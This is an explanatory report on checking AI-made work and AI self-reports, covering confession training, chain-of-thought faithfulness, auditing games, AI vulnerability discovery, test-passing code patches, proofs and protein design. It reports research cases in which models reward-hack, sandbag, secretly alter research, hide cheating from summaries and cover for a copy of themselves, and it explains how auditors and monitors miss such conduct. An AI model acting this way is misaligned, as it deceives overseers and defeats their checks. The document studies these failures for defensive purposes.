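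One model answered that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Asked again, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. Both answers are true of a cube, so they were consistent with each other. Questions about the other parts might have exposed the mistake. An octahedron has eight faces and twelve edges, and for any convex polyhedron the corners minus the edges plus the faces must equal two. With eight corners, the result is 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. But if the model had also given the cube's six faces, the result would have been two and this check would have missed the error.

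When a model's mistakes are consistent with each other, follow-up questions may never expose them, no matter how many the judge asks. For example, a model that is wrong about how an alloy ages could give matching wrong answers about every part made from it. The judge cannot tell from the answers alone whether this is happening.

A contradiction can also lead an examiner to reject a correct claim. In about 45% of the examinations where the examiner rejected a correct claim, the examinee had answered a follow-up question wrongly. A contradiction in an AI's account of a design is a good reason to look into that point, but the original statement may still be correct.

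When the question is what the model did, the judge may not need to compare the model's answers with each other, because the judge can check them against a record. If a model reports that all 40 tests passed but the log contains two failures, the report is wrong. The judge has no such record to check when the question is about effects that nobody has observed.

### Rewarding an honest report

If training penalises a model for admitting failures, the model will tend to learn to leave them out. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate self-report, which it calls a confession, after the main answer:

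1. The model completes the task, and a grader rewards the answer in the usual way.
2. A further message asks for the report. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate reward depends only on how honest and complete the report is. It never affects the reward for the task, so a model that cheated keeps whatever the cheating earned.

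Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare asking a model to report its own cheating to an anonymous tip line on which it can turn itself in. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has only a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours cheating. But even if a false denial also fools the report's grader half the time, an honest report earns more reward on average if the grader can verify it more than half the time. Barak and colleagues expect this to be common, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

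Suppose the grader accepts honest reports 90% of the time, and each reward is worth one point. The table shows the expected reward for a model that has cheated, and how it would change if the model lost its task reward for admitting that it cheated.

| What the model does after cheating | Task | Report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reports it, with separate rewards | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
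| Reports it and loses the task reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An honest report brings a higher reward than a denial only if the rewards are separate. Otherwise, denial would bring a slightly higher reward, even though honest reports are much easier to verify. Cheating is rewarded either way, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

The argument is much stronger for reports about what a model did than for reports about what its design will do. A model that tampered with a test can point to the line it changed, but if it warns that a coating may become toxic after thirty years, the grader may have no way to check. If the grader accepted such warnings less often than reassurances, then by the same argument, training would teach the model to reassure.

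### How well confessions worked

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to report it in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI found that almost all of these failures to report came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not recognised its mistake.

The wording suggests that the 4.4% is a share of all responses, in which case it doesn't show what proportion of failures went unreported. That proportion would be about 9% if the model failed in half of its responses and 22% if it failed in a fifth. Someone deciding whether to believe a report of no failures also needs to know how often the model fails.

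A further experiment tested the argument about rewards by using a weak model to grade both the answers and the reports. The tasks required sentences with set numbers of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write a number such as "(12)" after a sentence, whether or not the sentence had twelve words. As training went on, the grader became worse at noticing failures in the answers, but the reports became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all of its failures. In one report, it wrote that it had labelled its sentences with the required counts without meeting them.

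This is impressive evidence, because the same weak grader made the answers less trustworthy and the reports more trustworthy. But a wrong word count is easy to confirm once someone points it out, and the experiment does not show what would happen with failures that are hard to confirm even then.

In the January follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared the model's reports before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name a specific instruction it had broken, instead of just expressing uncertainty. Its reports changed little when it had behaved well. So the training had not simply taught the model to confess to everything, which would have resembled the mock jurors' general scepticism.

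Results appeared to get worse on one test, which looks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. After training, fewer reports were classed as full admissions of sandbagging. The researchers read the reports and found that most of the apparent misses were borderline. In these, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. The reports were accurate about what the model had done but left out why, which would matter most to someone using the score to judge its abilities.

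### What an honest report can leave out

Barak and colleagues point out that a model might answer honestly about everything the report covers and still not mention something nobody knew to ask about. The format is broader than a fixed checklist because it includes implicit objectives and uncertainties, but the model writes the list of objectives itself. If the model in the fusion generator case listed "the design should be hard to turn into a weapon", it would have to assess that objective. Otherwise, the grader would have to notice the gap, and a grader trained on similar material might overlook it too.

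There is some evidence that honesty learned in simple cases carries over to more serious ones. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to reveal details of their hidden objectives when questioned about sabotage tasks, even under pressure to conceal them. This makes the approach more promising for a model that is hiding something, though it would not help a model foresee an effect it had never considered.

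### What models have told questioners

Meinke's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* reports that, among the 2024 models tested, OpenAI's o1 kept up a false account in over 85% of follow-up interviews, while some others usually told the truth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports very rare cases of earlier versions trying to hide actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed, and no clear case in the final version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

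Sometimes a direct question is enough to get a true answer. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered a piece of AI research it had been assigned, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. In the fusion generator story, too, someone had to ask to get the true answer.

A model's summary of its own work may also leave out something in its reasoning text, or chain of thought, which many models write before they answer. Users often see only a summary of this text or none of it. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 frequently omitted or played down shortcuts in its summaries for users, although its reasoning text described them as cheating.

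### Explanations that omit what shaped the answer

Researchers can test whether an explanation leaves something out by changing one detail of the question, for example by adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint has probably influenced it, and they check whether the explanation mentions the hint. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Villa and colleagues stress that consistency can't replace faithfulness, since even a perfectly consistent explanation can have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

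*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which reasoning models were faithful as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint. It also reports a keyword search of open models' outputs, in which 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the answers to the user did. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives corresponding figures of 93.0% and 0.0% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A judge who reads only the answer may therefore miss an acknowledgment that appears in the reasoning.

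The exact rates depend on how researchers measure them. *Lie to Me* treats its keyword counts as a rough guide only. When it used an AI judge to classify the same explanations instead, it found overall faithfulness of 69.7%, and a method that combined text patterns and another model gave 82.6%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The steps it gives may have led to the answer even if they are incomplete. Searching the explanation for the hint can also mislead because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. The objection is reasonable, but someone deciding whether to rely on an answer would usually still want to know if a professor's supposed opinion had changed it.

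Recent models often ignore such hints, which makes the test less informative. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked instead for cases where a model's own preferences influence its answers. In one task, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the total number of spots on the world's giraffes. The user also mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. In one run, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure step by step to 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. A Qwen model stated that it was aiming for the side that helped the good cause.

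In a task closer to ordinary use, Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the user was considering one in OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that their estimates were biased. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI in this task.

In the task most relevant to artifacts, coding agents graded a set of written answers. One model had written all the answers, but labels attributed them to several models. Every agent tested gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, and mostly did not tell the user that the labels had affected the grades. Anthropic's Claude Code also favoured answers labelled as Claude's over GPT-4o's, while OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias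 in Claude Code but not in Codex. An AI that reviews designs could be swayed by similar labels and not report it.

Betley and colleagues note that the biases were often small. They developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of models. They call an influence "covert" if a user who took the model's statements at face value would be misled. The model need not intend to mislead, and it may deny a bias because it cannot detect it. The researchers found these biases, which no single answer would have revealed, by asking the same question many times with one detail changed. A judge can do the same when asking an AI to assess a design.

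Reasoning texts and confessions can complement each other. Barak and colleagues gave an AI monitor a model's reasoning text, its confession, or both, and tested whether the monitor could detect properties of the model's behaviour, such as the influence of a hint. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning text, though confessions sometimes improved the results. The researchers expect confessions to be more useful for detecting cheating. Confessions also worked when the model had written no reasoning, so they might remain useful if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

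### Confusion or intent

If a coding agent puts a bug into the program that monitors it, the agent may be trying to escape oversight or may have made a mistake. In 2026, Aditya and Gerson investigated several such ambiguous cases, mainly with open models whose reasoning they could read in full. They used the reasoning to form hypotheses about the cause, then changed one feature of the situation at a time to see whether the behaviour changed.

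One case was a sandbagging test much like the one on which confessions appeared to get worse. The model read in a file that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, it would not be deployed and would be trained to unlearn its abilities. DeepSeek's R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted it to do well or badly, so what looks like self-preservation may have been a misunderstanding. When Aditya and Gerson made the user's intentions clearer in several ways at once, the rate fell to 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero, although they were less confident about the cause because they could not read all of o3's reasoning.

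A simpler clarification worked less well. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs with an added sentence stating that the goal was to measure its maximum mathematical ability. Its reasoning often acknowledged the sentence but gave the file priority. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that confusion did not explain the underperformance.

Another case shows how a model's stated reasons can differ from what drives its behaviour. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's email asking investors for money, and discovered that the company's main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. When Aditya and Gerson required it to justify its changes, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of cases, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet removing the ethical problem reduced the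 warnings from 65% to 35% of runs, while removing the risk to investors reduced them only to 54%.

When asked an open question about its reasons, the model gave a long list of plausible ones without showing which mattered most. Its account was more accurate when it had to rank them. It then put human rights first most often, which agreed with the experiments. A judge who asks an AI why it chose one design over another could also get a long list of plausible reasons that doesn't show which mattered most.

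A third case shows the risk of treating another copy of the model as an independent witness. R1 found a note saying that an earlier copy of itself had made a test too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. Asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs. This fell to 7.4% when the note attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee instead. R1 evidently understood the question, because it concealed the tampering in only one of 86 runs when the earlier copy had done it for fun. In its reasoning, R1 often argued that it should act consistently with the earlier copy because they were the same model.

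A model's assessment of its own conduct can also depend on whether the question attributes that conduct to it. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using unreliable clues, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by reading the file that contained the number. When asked directly afterwards whether this was a legitimate solution, it said yes about 80% of the time, but it never said yes when the question described the same conduct in the third person. Aditya and Gerson caution that this shows how the model judges the conduct on reflection, not what it intended at the time. Still, a judge may get a franker assessment by showing the record of the work to a fresh session as somebody else's than by asking the model that did the work.

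A bug does the same damage whether it comes from confusion or intent, but the right response depends on the cause. If unclear instructions led the model to weaken a test, its developers can rewrite the instructions and check other work done under them. If the model weakened the test to conceal a fault, the developers have reason to recheck everything it has reported about its work, including reports that admitted no faults.

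## Red-team exercises: planted flaws and real ones

A judge who doubts a model's account of its own work can ask someone else to check the work for flaws. But if that person reports three flaws, nobody knows how many they missed. Organisers of a red-team exercise can plant flaws themselves and count how many go unfound, as researchers did when they put errors in papers and gave them to journal referees.

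Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a team finds 15 of 20 planted flaws in a program, along with 30 real ones. If the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, the team has found about three-quarters of them, so about ten remain. But organisers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and if the real ones are subtler, more than ten remain.

### Auditing games

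In an auditing game, one team trains an AI model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to have an objective related to reward hacking and to keep it secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective.

People who have learned the answer cannot play again, so Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used this game while developing them. The agents could chat with the model, search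 its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. The last two were key to winning, but a customer who receives an artifact from an AI company would usually have neither.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested whether auditors would accuse harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as switching languages. The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. They caught one of the underperforming models, missed the other and accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing. The opposing team had built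 the models to defeat the auditors, so auditors might do better against behaviour that arises by accident.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) set an easier test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide this from auditors, and added two harmless models. One researcher had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts of conversations between an automated auditor and the models. He classified all five correctly.

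The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall reports on the other two models left it out. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The engineers' objections before the Challenger launch were left out of the summaries in much the same way.

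Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging, but an auditor who catches such models only 37% of the time would still catch all three about once in 20 games.

### One search, many models

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They had trained the models not to confess, so simply asking them about their behaviour would rarely have been enough. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, because a judge would still have to work out which guess to believe.

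The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write a varied batch of prompts and collected all the replies, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

Results varied widely around these averages. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Two searches with similar averages can also find different behaviors. Using chat alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read summaries from an automated red-teaming tool, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the tendency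 to defer in 41.

The investigator sometimes had the evidence but did not recognise it. In one case, the summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation. The investigator took this for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy but finding the right one among many possibilities is hard. Wentworth's worry that people do not know what to ask therefore also applies to AI questioners.

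*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is also uncertain how well these results carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. Narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, but a model that never mentions its bias may be harder to catch. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that an auditor limited to questioning was more successful with models that stated their planted bias in their reasoning text.

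### From a model to a program or a design

In all these games, auditors examined a model, and every reply was a sample of its behaviour. An auditor looking for flattery could therefore observe it directly. This makes auditing games more like testing an artifact than questioning its maker. They show how hard it is to search a large range of possible behaviour, which is also a problem with programs. They are much less informative about designs and biological sequences, which nobody can observe in action without building them or trusting a simulation.

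Liu and Yang (2026) experimented with something closer to an artifact in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight programs to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk, for example at a certain age. GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 programs three times. It could not see inside them, but it could enter details for any imaginary patient and read the prediction.

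GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the program with the smallest reversed effect. This is much better than the auditing-game results, but the flaws were large and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A conventional script written to find these kinds of flaw found all 24.

The model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but minor, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the program. Runs on programs without a planted flaw produced more reports on average (17.3) than runs on programs with one (10.0). But the planted flaw was at the top of the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so a judge with little time would have done well to start there.

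An accurate description of a program can also be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight original programs, such as two symptoms that together raised the predicted risk. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

The US defence research agency DARPA has run a much larger exercise with ordinary software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, in which systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The programs contained 63 known flaws, most of them written by hand by the organisers, and some tasks had no planted flaw. According to *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), one system, designed to find only certain kinds of flaw,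 found seven planted flaws and three unplanted ones. The organisers could compare the seven with the 23 known flaws in the Java programs, but they had no total of unplanted flaws to compare the three with.

### The surge of 2026

AI systems now find unplanted flaws in large numbers. Most of the evidence is about vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 new entries from January to October 2026 in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4–2.8% of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder, but most entries don't name any tool, so the true share is probably higher.

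Many of the flaws are old. Where the age of the code is known, reports of serious flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Every earlier review and test of that code had either missed these flaws or not led to a report.

Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, by its own account, and publishes the results on a dashboard with a ledger of individual findings. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

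| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of everything reported, up from 6% on 22 May, when the dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, according to a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026). Anthropic counts a report as "fixed" when the project has adopted a patch, and it lowered some totals in November after finding duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

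An unfixed report may be wrong or unimportant, or it may be waiting for someone with time to deal with it. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so errors probably explain few of the unfixed reports in that group. Lbath and colleagues calculate that maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that a firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. They also found that maintainers fixed only 26% of the reports from an older bulk-reporting system, which didn't involve language models, within 90 days. Maintainers had fixed 82 of 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, which sends far fewer. These programmes differ in many ways, but the figures suggest that maintainers' lack of time is a large part of the problem.

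Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, is more sceptical. About five months into the project, the dashboard listed 421 fixes, but the ledger marked only 202 findings as fixed. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity and the maintainers only 51.3%, so even a real flaw may be less serious than the AI reports. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who confirmed one of five findings as a vulnerability. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

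The surge is still strong evidence that searching an artifact directly is worthwhile, rather than relying on its makers to report its flaws. Agreement among AI reviewers is a poor substitute for running the program. For example, *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents, including some told to find fault, unanimously agreed that a reported flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL was real. A single test showed that it did not exist.

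### Estimating what a search missed

The number of flaws a search finds does not show what share it missed, because the total is unknown. Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects by November. A project with no reports might have no flaws, flaws still waiting for review, or flaws the models did not notice. Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems by how many of their reports are correct, because nobody knows what the systems miss in real software.

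Testing reviewers on old flaws gives a known total to score them against. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, gave AI reviewers Airbnb code as it stood before the company fixed known vulnerabilities. The best model found 57% of 40 flaws when it reviewed the change that introduced each one. When models searched the whole codebase, the best found 69% of 49 flaws. These flaws are real, but somebody had already found them, so the models may miss a larger share of the flaws that nobody has found.

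Miss rates also depend heavily on the searcher. In *Veritas* (2026), the task was to find 20 known flaws in compiled programs without access to the source code. Two general coding agents found 25% and 35% of the flaws, and a system built for this task found 90%.

Researchers can also estimate how many flaws a search missed by comparing it with an independent search of the same artifact. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) used an AI agent to set up symbolic execution, a technique that works out which inputs would make a program fail. It found 221 confirmed bugs in 11 web applications. Asking the same model to look for bugs directly produced 1,824 but missed a third of the 221. If the 221 were a fair sample of all the bugs, the direct search would have missed about 900. They were not a fair sample, because most of the missed ones involved unusual inputs that a reader easily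 overlooks. The direct search may therefore have done better on other kinds of bugs. However, the estimate leaves out bugs that neither method can find.

A third approach is to check a sample of what the search discarded. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a search for vulnerabilities in add-on packages for AI agents. The researchers checked samples of the packages that their filters had discarded, and estimated that they had found about 89% of the vulnerable packages and missed about 39. However, they did not sample the packages that passed the first filter but in which their code scanner found nothing, so they could not say how many flaws the scanner had missed.

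## What tests of code, proteins and hardware reveal

A reported flaw is unconfirmed until someone runs the program, builds the device or measures the molecule. One test overturned the unanimous opinion of more than 80 AI agents about OpenSSL. But a program, device or molecule can pass all its tests and still be unfit for use.

### Programs that pass their tests

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI writes a patch (a change to the code), and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether it solves the problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a review of 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed, by four maintainers of three of these projects. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

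The adjustment is based on human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers reviewed 47 of these without knowing who wrote each one, and approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score.

Some of the rejected AI patches were just badly written. Others passed the tests but broke another part of the program or did not solve the original problem. Fussy reviewing probably doesn't explain all the rejections, because the results were similar when the researchers also counted patches that were more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

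Failing the tests was much stronger evidence of whether a patch was valid than passing them. The maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

Current models may do better, because the newest model in the study dates from 2025 and each AI had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. But the tasks were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, and a larger program has more places for a hidden effect.

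*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes PatchDiff, a tool that compares an AI's patch with the developers' solution and automatically writes tests on which the two behave differently. PatchDiff exposed patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but did not behave like the correct solution. The study recommends paying more attention to patches that make additional changes to a program's behaviour. It also found that the benchmark overstated success because it left out test files that the developers had not modified when they fixed the problem.

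PatchDiff needs a correct solution to compare against, which someone judging a new program usually doesn't have. A difference isn't always a mistake, since two different programs can both be acceptable. Tests can also reject valid programs, as some did in BigCodeBench. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, is that developers often write tests to check one specific change.

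The rejected patches had passed their tests, so a judge would learn more by asking the maker what else the patch changes and which tests cover those changes.

### What a formal proof settles

A proof can cover inputs that nobody could test one by one. For example, a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test them all. A proof based on how the function works can show that it is right for every pair.

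A proof assistant can verify a proof that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program must do, but it cannot confirm that the specification captures what people want.

A short example shows how a wrong specification lets a hidden effect through:

1. A company wants a program that sorts its customer list by name.
2. Its specification requires that no name in the output comes before an alphabetically earlier one.
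3. An AI supplies a program that always returns an empty list.
4. The proof assistant accepts the proof, because an empty list has no names out of order.
5. The company runs the program, replaces its customer list with the output, and loses every customer's details.

A second requirement, that the output contain exactly the same customers as the input, would rule out this program. A program could still meet both requirements but take a week to finish or send a copy of the list to a stranger. Each further requirement rules out one more problem that somebody has noticed.

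Proofs also rest on assumptions about the software and hardware around a program. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. The causes included mistakes in the specifications and in the unverified code that connected the proven parts to the rest of the computer. They found no mistakes in the proven protocols.

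If a proof shows that a program meets its specification, the judge can read only the specification, which is often shorter than the program. It helps to ask a critic whether a bad program could also meet the specification. If the critic offers one that meets it by returning an empty list, anyone can see the problem without trusting the critic.

### Proteins that bind

No comparable proof exists for what a new protein will do in a cell, so laboratories have to make the protein and measure what it does. A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Many medicines work by attaching to a target protein in the body, so designers often start by looking for a small protein that binds to the target.

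In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026), OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes using reasoning and ordinary code, but in the first round specialist software chose the amino acids and filtered the candidates.

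An 11% success rate is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of candidates, but it means that nearly nine out of ten designs failed after passing the computer filters. The rate depends heavily on the task. When the model wrote new sequences for a known structure instead of starting from scratch, 85% of the designs bound for one target and 62% bound for another.

A model that can design working protein binders can still be unreliable on other questions about proteins. When OpenAI's best internal model had to predict complete structures from sequences alone, it averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a specialist predictor averaged 0.93. The general model could therefore give a poor answer about the shape of an unfamiliar sequence, even though the same family of models had designed working binders.

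A larger experiment compares an AI's expectations with measurements more directly. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models chose and ran specialist design software without human help on any design decision. The models returned 30 ranked designs for each target in each campaign, and two outside laboratories measured them without knowing the rankings. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound their targets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes 10–15% as typical. In the three main campaigns, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound.

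The ranking was therefore informative, but the scores behind it did little to predict which targets would fail. On the three least successful targets, only four of 210 designs bound. Their median scores were 0.68 to 0.70, barely below the 0.72 for a target on which 54 of 90 designs bound. A judge who asked about the scores would have received similar answers for a near-total failure and a clear success. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* similarly cautions that it is often unclear whether protein models that do better in computer evaluations are more useful in practice.

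Measurements need interpretation too. The two laboratories' results agreed for 89% of the designs they both tested. Another target clumped under the test conditions, so nobody could interpret the measurements of the 120 designs made for it.

### One property at a time

A protein that binds to its target may still do nothing useful there. It may also attach to other proteins, fall apart in the bloodstream or provoke an immune reaction. These properties depend on different features of the molecule and its surroundings, so each needs its own test. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on the proteins' potency or toxicity. Shanehsazzadeh says the study's main limitation is its restriction to binding, since nobody tested the designs for biological activity or confirmed their structures.

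Suppose OpenAI's 35 binders each had to pass four more tests, with an independent 50% chance of passing each one. On average, only about two would pass all four. The 50% is invented, but the example shows how quickly a list of promising designs can shrink when each test measures something new.

A design that passes one test can fail a closely related one. Drug developers often need a protein that binds a human target to bind the animal version too, so that they can study it in animals. In the Claude experiment, 68 of 69 binders to one human target also bound the mouse version, but for another target only 2 of 36 did. Overall similarity does not explain the difference, because both mouse proteins match their human versions equally closely. The number of differences at the site where each design was meant to attach did not predict the result either.

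Tests for unwanted binding were much narrower. In five of the sets of measurements, one laboratory also tested whether the designs bound to a single unrelated protein. Human cells have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, so a design that doesn't bind to one unrelated protein could still bind to many others.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order the DNA for a new protein from a commercial supplier, which gives someone other than the designer a chance to examine the order. The US Department of Health and Human Services published guidance for suppliers in 2023, and the UK government did so in 2024.

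Both sets of guidance ask suppliers to screen the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences that call for extra care. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. If something raises concern, trained staff investigate before deciding whether to fill the order, and the supplier keeps records.

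The comparison uses the sequence itself, so it does not depend on how the AI or the customer describes the sequence. The supplier does ask questions when checking the customer, but it can compare the answers with outside evidence, for example to confirm that the customer works at the named institution. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a study in *Science* that tested screening software on AI-designed proteins and led to improvements in the software.

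Screening is a safety check before manufacture. It cannot show whether the protein will fold properly, treat a disease or have side effects.

### Circuits that engineers cannot explain

Electronics has a clearer example of a design that works although nobody can explain it. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and its collaborators published an AI method for designing parts of high-frequency wireless chips. Engineers usually start by adjusting familiar shapes, but the AI starts from the desired electrical behaviour and can arrange metal in almost any pattern. A neural network predicts how each pattern will behave, which avoids a slow physical simulation for every candidate.

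Many of the resulting layouts look random. Sengupta said people cannot really understand them, but that they can work better than conventional ones. He also said that the AI still produces some faulty designs, which human designers have to correct. An engineer can measure how a finished chip handles signals at each frequency without knowing why its layout works, but not knowing why makes it harder to predict how the chip will behave outside the measured range.

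Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran into this problem in 1996, when he used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a small area of a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The algorithm tested many configurations on the real chip, kept the better ones, and combined and randomly altered them to produce the next generation. After several thousand generations, the circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly, without the clock that normally synchronizes a digital circuit's steps.

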